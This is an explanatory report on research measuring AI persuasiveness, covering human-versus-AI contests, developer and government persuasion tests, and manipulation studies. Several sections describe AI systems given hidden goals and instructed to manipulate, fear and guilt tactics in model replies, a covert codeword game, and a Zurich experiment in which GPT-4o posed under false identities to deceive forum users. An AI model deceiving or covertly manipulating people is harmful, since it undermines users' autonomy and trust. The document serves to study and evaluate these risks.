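2. **Attitude.** People report how far they agree with something before and after. This shows that their answer moved, but not that they care about the issue or will act on it.
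3. **Stated intention.** People say they will sign, donate or vote. Saying so costs nothing.
4. **Real action.** People sign or pay, and the researchers record it.
5. **Lasting change.** The researchers come back weeks or months later and find the difference still there.

Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of persuasiveness may overestimate real influence. They used measures closer to belief or behaviour wherever a study offered one, but two of their 12 comparisons still rest on ratings. Ratings are also a doubtful way to choose between messages, because people who enjoy arguments may rate every message highly and also change their minds easily. Ratings and persuasion would then correlate across people, but that correlation wouldn't show which message works better.

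Real actions differ in how much effort or money they require. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign. This takes more effort than ticking a box, but much less than campaigning for a weekend. In the charity experiment described earlier, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus they had just received, which is easier than donating their own savings.

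A one-off action and a lasting attitude are evidence of different things, so neither is always the better measure. The effect on actions can also fade. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later and could no longer detect an effect of the earlier conversation, whether it had been with the AI or a professional fundraiser.

Attitudes and actions can also diverge when measured at the same moment. Someone who rates a cause at 90 may move only to 92 during a conversation but sign the petition, because they already agreed and just needed a push. Someone else may move from 20 to 40 and still not want to sign. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while actions changed mostly among those who did. Across 15 combinations of model and type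 of conversation, they found almost no correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing, though with so few combinations they could have missed a moderate one. Their second experiment could not settle the question either, because it compared only eight strategies, all with fairly similar effects on signing. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the chatbot that changes the most opinions will also collect the most signatures.

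### Design choices that change the result

Much of the variation between studies comes from how researchers design them, including whether people read a single message or have a conversation. In a study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A finding about AI-written leaflets therefore doesn't carry over to chatbots.

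The result of a study comparing AI with people depends on who those people are and how hard they try. The study of debaters offered its human persuaders very different terms.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 | Prizes up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation | 3 hours of practice |
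| Elite debaters | £30 | The same | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | Prizes up to £1,000 | A week's notice of the issues |

It is easy for an AI to be more persuasive than a member of the public who has not prepared and has little at stake. The chat software also affects the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could borrow text from another AI, but this also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in answers they had written in advance.

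The choice of issue affects how far people's opinions can move. Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can move only 5 points further in its favor. For part of the study of 19 models, the researchers chose issues with moderate public support to avoid this limit. The average effect was 9.4 points among all participants but 15.2 among those who disagreed at the start, so studies in which the AI argues against each participant's existing view will tend to report larger effects than studies that assign positions regardless of that view. People may also hold weaker opinions on unfamiliar issues. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because they expected more room for persuasion on an issue that American politicians seldom discuss.

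A result is also specific to the model tested and the instructions it was given. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points. Companies update their chatbots often, so by the time a study is published, the version it tested may have hardly any users left.

Persuasion also depends on what participants know about their partner. In the study of debaters, the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They also didn't ask them to guess, because most people took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) distinguished knowing that a partner is an AI from knowing its aim. It showed some participants an "AI-generated" label and others the same label with the chatbot's instructions,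 including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Disclosing the aim reduced persuasion.

### Would the same thing happen in ordinary life?

Participants in these studies chose to take surveys for money, and many have taken a lot of them. In the study of debaters, the AI's advantage held in people's first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. This makes it less likely that the result came from an unusual group of volunteers, but people who would never agree to such a conversation might still react differently.

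Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the purpose in advance. The results did not change, and even paying people to give the expected answer did not produce a consistent effect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) deliberately hinted at the desired answer in 11 standard tasks and estimated limits on the distortion that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A distortion of that size would account for less than a third of the 0.43 in the worked example. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, also concluded that the problem is usually limited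 and good design can normally deal with it.

Another possible explanation for these results, as the blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) suggests, is that participants weren't paying enough attention to work out what the researchers wanted. If so, these results may not be reassuring about conversations with AI, because someone who has spent 14 minutes replying to a partner who argues hard for one side has probably noticed which way the researchers want their views to move.

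A long follow-up helps distinguish real persuasion from politeness, because people have little reason to keep up a polite answer for months. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about the small effect that remained months after their conversations. The remaining effect is good evidence that part of the original effect was real, but it can't show how much of the rest was a genuine change of mind that faded and how much was never a change of mind at all. Most studies follow people for much less time, and many stop within minutes of the conversation.

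Forced attention may be the biggest difference between experiments and ordinary life. A standard study pays people to have a persuasive conversation and measures its effect. Outside the study, they can close the window, change the subject or never raise politics at all. If a conversation moves people by 13 points but only 2% of the population has one, the average effect on the population is about a quarter of a point. Velez and colleagues found that one required conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion in more ordinary use, and even during those eight weeks they paid people to talk to the chatbot at least ten times a week. Experiments could also underestimate persuasion, since people in a survey meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, rather than an assistant they use every day.

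### How people picture the AI

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, communication researchers Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that the standard design leaves out too much of what happens in a conversation. Most experiments, they say, treat a chatbot like a dose of medicine, although its effect depends on what people believe they are talking to. One person may picture an expert who has read everything, and another a company's mouthpiece. People also differ in how they think the system works and in how well they can judge where its claims come from. If researchers measure none of this, they may credit a chatbot's arguments with an effect that came from trust in machines.

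Wardle and colleagues take their examples from the published transcripts of a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Researchers have long known that people tend to trust a computer more when it seems human, but some participants in these transcripts attributed human faults to the chatbot and used them as reasons to dismiss it. One told the chatbot that it believed anything written down, and another that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Some became angry. An average can hide such reactions, because the overall effect can still be substantial when most people move towards the chatbot's position and a few move further away.

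Wardle and colleagues also ask whether the treatment in the DebunkBot experiment was the instructions, the model or the conversation that each participant helped to create. DebunkBot wrote about 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions, and no two conversations were the same. It often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling based on open questions and reflective listening, without being told to. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts and model versions, and to check whether rewording the prompts changes the results.

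The basic comparison still holds, because random assignment spreads trusting and suspicious people evenly across the groups, apart from chance. The difference between the groups is therefore a fair estimate of the average effect of this chatbot, with these instructions, on these people. Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised trials remain essential for detecting such effects. Their objection is stronger against claims about why the chatbot worked, or about how it would do in a country where people picture AI differently. Their evidence is also limited, since quotations from people who resisted show that these beliefs exist but not how much they change the average result. Experiments could measure that by asking people beforehand what they think a chatbot is, or by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same chatbot.

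## How do developers and governments test AI models for persuasion?

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test it for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Some developers have included persuasion or manipulation among these abilities. A randomised experiment with people is the most direct way to measure either, but it takes time and money. Developers have therefore also built quicker tests in which software replaces the human participants.

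### Why a threshold for persuasion is hard to set

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for extra safeguards. To set one, the developer works out how a model could cause severe harm, decides what abilities that would require, and looks for ways to test for them. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to either hold it back or add protections, such as tighter security or closer monitoring of users.

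OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk for persuasion, as it did for hacking, biological and similar weapons, and models that act on their own. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower.

| Level | Persuasion | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Matches a low-quality article | Helps only with side tasks, such as translation |
| Medium | Matches typical human writing, or a talk with a random person | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example twice as fast |
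| High | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Finds ways into well-defended systems without human help |
| Critical | Can get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Builds working attacks on all software without human help |

The critical level corresponds to superhuman persuasion in the strong sense. The lower levels mattered to OpenAI because strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce any amount of content at its own level at almost no cost.

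These levels are hard to apply. The AI systems that beat elite debaters are clearly above medium, but that result doesn't show whether they could match a country-wide change agent, and no experiment can include a whole country. OpenAI described its levels as speculative.

Hacking is easier to test than persuasion because an attack either works or fails, and testers can rebuild the target computer afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) could therefore give exact scores. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind also asked experts what each stage of more than ten major cyberattacks had cost, to estimate how much money AI could save an attacker.

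Biological risk is harder to measure, since nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a weapon. But experts can compare the model's instructions with what is already online, and an outside laboratory has run a randomised trial of how much models help novices with practical lab work. Google DeepMind says it is an open question how well such tests predict real harm.

Whether an attempt at persuasion works depends on the listener as well as the model. Most persuasion is legal and often useful, so a model's skill at it isn't in itself a sign of danger. Serious harm might also come from small effects on millions of people. Testers can't try the worst cases, because doing participants real harm would be unethical. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that experiments therefore have to use low stakes, which leaves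 readers to guess what would happen at higher ones.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities it closely tracks. Its recent models had already reached the medium level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks an ability only if the harm it risks is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

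OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and supporting laws and standards that help people see where content came from, and that it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. A high persuasion rating would have blocked a release under the 2023 rules, but no persuasion score can block one under the 2025 framework.

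The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly that OpenAI no longer listed persuasion even among the abilities it marked for further research. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best things about the original framework, and that other companies' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna, of the research organisation RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

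OpenAI's reasoning works best for harms that people can notice and repair, such as a wave of misleading campaign messages, and less well for a gradual loss of agency. A permanent loss of control would be impossible to remedy, but nobody knows how to measure the risk of that in a model before its release, so a rule that requires harms to be measurable will leave it out, however serious it is. A ban on political campaigning doesn't address this risk either, because it restricts OpenAI's customers and not an assistant's influence on its own users.

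Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it announced a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version of its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), keeps the threshold. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. The April version also added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm in some areas, such as biology, but not for manipulation.

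The definition doesn't specify how large a change is "substantial", so the answer depends heavily on who decides. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the whole policy for relying on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than material made without AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It also concluded that the model was below the level that would trigger a closer look.

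The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to its AI Act, also names harmful manipulation as a risk. A developer that signs the code has a reason to test for manipulation even if its own policy omits it. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU defines manipulation mainly by its harmful results. They argue that tests before release should also count manipulative attempts, because at that stage testers can reliably observe how a model behaves.

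### Forum replies and written arguments

OpenAI's best-known persuasion test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models wrote replies in the style of the forum, and paid raters judged how good the arguments were. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile, above roughly 78 in every 100 people who had chosen to reply on the forum.

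This shows that a model can write a good forum post. But the raters were not the people the posts were meant to persuade, so the test measured how persuasive the posts seemed to raters rather than whether they changed anyone's mind.

Researchers in Zurich later ran a test on the forum itself. Without telling its users, they had GPT-4o reply to posts under false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. By Linch's account, the model reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. Linch takes the gap between this result and the earlier one as evidence that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do.

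That may be right, but the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's is based on raters' judgments of arguments, while the Zurich one is based on how often people changed their minds. Invented life stories may also explain much of the Zurich result. The experiment was widely condemned for deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. Developers have no acceptable way to measure how persuasive a model is when it lies to unsuspecting people.

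Anthropic's 2024 study of written arguments measured changes in opinion. People said how far they agreed with a claim, read an argument for it by a person or a model, and answered again. Linch sums up the result as rough parity between human writers and Claude 3, Anthropic's model at the time. A change in opinion is better evidence of influence than a rating, but participants could only read the argument, not reply to it. Conversations usually change opinions more than single messages do, so the model may still be more persuasive than people in dialogue.

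### Games between models

Some tests involve only AI models. In OpenAI's game MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another to hand over pretend money. In MakeMeSay, also from OpenAI, one model tries to make another say a secret codeword.

Suppose the codeword in MakeMeSay is "umbrella". The attacking model might chat about the weather and ask what the other model would take on a walk in the rain. If the reply contains "umbrella", the attacker wins. It loses if it says the codeword itself, if the other model guesses the codeword, or if 15 turns pass without success. The attacker's score is the share of games it wins.

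xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the safety report that Elon Musk's AI company published with its model in April, uses MakeMeSay as its test of manipulation. Against a version of the older and smaller Grok 3 Mini, Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, compared with 13% for its predecessor Grok 4. xAI reasoned that a model that does badly at such a simple game is unlikely to pose a significant risk through advanced persuasion.

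In experiments with people by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, Grok 4.20 was one of the AI systems that outperformed expert persuaders. The two results are compatible, because steering a chat towards a word without arousing suspicion takes different skills from arguing for a policy. A low score at MakeMeSay is therefore poor evidence that a model is unpersuasive.

The game is cheap to run, easy to score exactly, and easy to repeat with every new model. A high score would show some skill at covert influence, but testers would still have to find out whether the same tricks work on people, who get bored, suspicious or offended, and can walk away.

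### Software in place of people

Tests can also use a model as a simulated listener, or as a judge that scores a conversation. There is some evidence that model judges are useful. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, the 2024 review mentioned earlier, cites an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's.

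Simulated listeners are harder to trust. In their survey of the field, *Must Read*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) report that users can persuade models to break their own safety rules, but warn that what sways a model may not sway a person. A developer that relied on simulated listeners might therefore focus on tricks that work only on models and miss those that work only on people. A model used as a judge could also be swayed by the text it grades, and give it a high score for that reason.

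When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones, the persuading model used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the simulated people responded differently. Simulated conversations can therefore misrepresent how a model behaves with real people, as well as how much it persuades them.

Model judges do best on narrow tasks that researchers have checked against human answers. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge's ability to detect manipulative tactics on 499 replies about public policy, using 5,401 annotations from paid workers plus more from experts and their own team. They then used the judge only on conversations about public policy, because it might not work as well on health or finance.

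### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

A model may be able to manipulate people but refuse, or it may try and fail. Some tests measure only whether it tries. PersuSafety, for example, checks whether models refuse requests for unethical persuasion and how pressure changes their answers. Refusals are reassuring about ordinary use, but they reveal little about what would happen if someone bypassed the model's safety training.

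The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues measured both attempts and success, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

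- One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Another group talked to Gemini 3 Pro with the same kind of hidden goal, but with instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up.
- The control group read cards that favoured one side.

Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment to support a cause or try a supplement. Because the control group also read one-sided material, the results measure the conversation's effect beyond that of the material, not the model's full effect compared with no persuasion.

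The researchers counted attempts at manipulation by looking for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency and attacks on another group of people. In the conversations about policy, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Telling a model to win someone over can therefore produce some manipulation even when the model is also told not to deceive.

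On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the version that manipulated more did not do detectably better than the other. Beliefs tended to change more in conversations where the model attacked other groups, and less in those where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations. The model might, for example, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

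The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. On health, people who talked to the version that was not instructed to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The health cards looked like reviews by other users, which may have made them unusually convincing, and participants found the model duller when it discussed health. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Testing one topic in one country could therefore easily mislead a developer about other topics and countries.

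The study shows how well a model with a hidden goal persuades people but, like other experiments that measure changes of opinion, it doesn't separate manipulation from honest argument. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, adds that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. The company plans to test audio, video and models that can act on their own, and is looking for an ethical way to study deeply held personal beliefs.

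### Persuasion that nobody asked for

All these tests give the model a goal or a request to persuade. In a 2026 audit, Poungpeth and colleagues examined what models do without one. They took 40 questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and everyday explanations, and simulated users with 15 styles of reply, such as arguing, venting or telling a story. They ran every combination of question and style on five models, once with minimal instructions and once with an order to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations. One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the techniques in all the replies, including its own.

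Nearly every ordinary reply contained a persuasive technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of Reddit users' replies. Reddit users relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Poungpeth and colleagues worry that this much encouragement could support harmful beliefs or lead people to rely on a chatbot instead of seeking professional help.

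The comparison with deliberate persuasion reveals more than the overall count. When told to persuade, the models more often framed issues to suit their case, and they mostly stopped inviting users to think things over. Such invitations appeared in only 3.7% of replies, down 17.6 percentage points. A similar drop in a new model's ordinary replies could be an early sign that its training had made it pushier.

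The audit is cheap enough to repeat as a safety test for each new model, but the users were simulated and the labels are uncertain. Two human experts agreed well on the labels overall, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally, however common it was, which suggests weaker agreement on the rare ones. Those include some of the techniques that are most important for a safety test to catch, such as threats.

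### What large human studies cost

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, relies on large randomised experiments. It ran the study of 19 models described earlier, which covered more than 76,000 people and over 700 political issues. The study examined what makes a model persuasive, such as its size, its training, or the information it has about the listener. Such findings can help governments anticipate how persuasive future models might be, which a pass-or-fail result for a single model can't do.

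Anna Gausen, a researcher at the Institute, explained the choice in her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025). She said an automated test can spot persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but their effect depends on the reader, what they already thought and their situation. The Institute also studies deception and whether models try to form relationships with users. By the end of 2025, it had tested nearly 100,000 people across all this work. A developer that tests only how persuasive its model's arguments are would miss influence that comes from a user's attachment to the model.

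Studies have to be large because the differences between models can be small. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model moves opinions 2 points further than the last one, on a scale where people's ratings have a standard deviation of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 3,500 people to talk to each model, though adjusting for the ratings they gave before the conversation could reduce the number considerably. Paying all 7,000 people £12 an hour for half an hour each would cost £42,000. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take only about 140 people per model. So when a developer reports no significant improvement over its earlier models, the result is more reassuring if the study was large.

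A company that spends billions on AI can afford £42,000, so time may be the greater obstacle. Linch notes that until June 2026, published studies covered only models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI cites the speed of its releases as a reason to run automated tests on every model and occasionally check those tests with slower, deeper studies.

That arrangement could work for persuasion too, if models that score higher on the quick test also change more people's minds. Researchers could check this by putting a dozen models through both a game such as MakeMeSay and the same experiment with people. The Institute already has the human results for 19 models, so researchers would only need to run the game on those that are still available.

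## Are language models more persuasive than people?

In written conversation, the best language models are now more persuasive than skilled people who have prepared for the task and can earn money by doing it well. Older models sometimes did better than people and sometimes only matched them, depending on the model, the task and the people they were compared with.

### The first contests

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the earliest live contests between people and a language model. In the study, 900 people were assigned to debate either GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, or another participant, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The software chose each person's side. Debates lasted about ten minutes and consisted of an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants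 rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and afterwards. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and use these details to tailor arguments.

GPT-4 did best when it had this information. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side were then 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. This means that if someone picked one debate of each kind at random and the results differed, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the information, GPT-4's lead over people was small enough to be due to chance. People who had the information did no better than people who didn't.

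The paper originally concluded that personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported an error in their comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information. The corrected difference is still large, at 49% higher odds with the information, but the confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than people, but it doesn't show that the information was the reason.

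The debate format probably made GPT-4 less persuasive. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so the human debaters wrote more than it did. About three-quarters of its opponents realised they were debating an AI. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards their opponent's side, so this belief didn't seem to make them harder to persuade. That is only a correlation, and some people may have guessed they were facing an AI because the arguments were so good.

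The people in these debates had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave human persuaders an incentive. In their study, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and were rewarded for right answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the software told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

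| | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it about twice as much when arguing for incorrect ones. Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. A persuader with no influence would have scored about 50%, because roughly half the assigned answers were wrong.

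Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans' success stayed level. Quiz takers seem to have grown wary when they noticed Claude arguing for an answer they were confident was wrong. After that, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They showed no similar change towards human persuaders. This suggests that people can learn to distrust an AI system quickly, but the quiz made that unusually easy by having Claude argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Users would get few such warnings from an assistant that is nearly always right about things they can check.

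When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, the model was not clearly more persuasive than people overall. It was better than people at arguing for wrong answers, but not detectably better at arguing for right ones. This comparison is weaker than the first because the human results came from the earlier experiment and covered only the types of question that both experiments used. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every model could be more persuasive than people, as Claude was.

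Experienced debaters offered stronger competition. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) set Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model, against 20 of them in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama had a win rate of 51.2%, not significantly different from 50%, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters thought it was clearer and more confident than the human debaters, but scored it about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality.

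This kind of debate measures a different skill from the quiz, because a debater needs to impress the people watching and can win without changing the opponent's mind. The raters' own views did tend to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether that was Llama or a person.

### Averaging the early results

In December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues published a meta-analysis of seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between language models and people. On average, they found almost no difference in persuasiveness, with the models ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g).

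If people's ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, the models' lead of 0.02 standard deviations is about half a point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 points in favour of people to 2.8 in favour of models. The p-value was .530, which means that if there were no average difference, more than half of repetitions would produce a gap at least this large by chance.

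Even studies that measure exactly the same thing get slightly different results, because each recruits different people. A second figure, I², estimates how much of the variation between results is beyond what this kind of chance would produce. It was about 76%, so the studies were probably measuring different things. If models beat people by ten points at one task and lost by ten at another, the average difference would be zero, which would be wrong for both tasks.

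The average is also a poor guide to how persuasive current models are. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4, and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues stopped looking for studies on 22 May 2025, so the average includes no models released since then.

The earliest studies tended to favour people, and the average rose to about zero as Hölbling and colleagues added later ones. Better models may be the reason, but the later studies were also more likely to use conversations. To separate these explanations, the researchers analysed the model, the format and the topic together. In that analysis, conversations favoured models much more than single messages did, by about half a standard deviation. It also ranked the GPT-3 models above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and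 colleagues warn that twelve results are too few to separate so many influences.

### AI against champions

The contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues is much larger than any of these and used newer models. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 participants talked with people, AI systems or a neutral chatbot. The AI systems came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten British policy issues, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

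The researchers worked hard to find good human persuaders. For one group, they held a four-round tournament over three weeks with 1,154 ordinary people, then invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The elite debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for about nine years on average. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more canvassing conversations in their careers. The researchers paid these persuaders more than the random members of the public and offered them the large prizes described earlier.

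The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. The table gives Hackenburg and colleagues' results in points on the 100-point agreement scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Winners of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
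| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

On these estimates, the gap between the AI and the elite debaters was larger than the gap between the debaters and random members of the public. If the standard deviation were 30, the AI's lead over the debaters would be about 0.15 standard deviations, well above the range that Hölbling and colleagues estimated for the average of the older studies. The AI systems led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

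Averages could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers estimated how persuasive each person was in the first two experiments. They made 318 estimates for 275 people because some debaters returned for the second experiment. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9.

Each person's score rests on few conversations, typically between eight and 25, so an ordinary persuader could score very highly by luck. To guard against this, the statistical model pulled each score towards the average for that person's group, which could also have hidden someone exceptional. When the researchers removed the adjustment, three of the 318 scores were far enough above the AI average to look significant. If everyone tested had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have reached that level by luck alone. Some people may still be more persuasive than these systems, but they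 must be rare among the kinds of persuader that the researchers tested.

### Coaching the debaters

Board game players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know whether persuaders could do the same. They invited the debaters back, and 43 of the 56 came. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Before competing again, they had about 16 hours of paid preparation and seven hours of live practice. They also earned about £267 each in bonuses for persuading people, on top of their hourly pay.

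After the coaching, their messages were 19% longer, and they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI systems in the same experiment. The gap before coaching was 6.0 points. The table shows 4.6 because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.

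The coached debaters had the highest persuasive effect of any human group, at 9.7 points. Eight hours of coaching is little compared with nine years of competitive debating, and longer training might achieve more. But these debaters had better feedback than most working persuaders get, since a campaigner rarely finds out how much a conversation changed someone's mind.

### Was it a fair contest?

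The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. When the researchers made an AI write replies of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

The contest was therefore a lopsided test of skill with words, and it doesn't show that an AI chooses better arguments than a champion debater or expresses them better. But the unconstrained contest is more relevant for judging how AI could affect people's opinions, because chatbots respond at full speed in ordinary use. A campaign choosing between hiring people and using a chatbot will also care about the result of a conversation, and the chatbot's speed is part of what it would be paying for.

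The rules also made the human persuaders' task harder. They couldn't paste in prepared text or begin typing a reply while the other person was still writing. Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that the humans lost because they relied on facts and figures, where the AI is strong. In 71% of the human persuaders' conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

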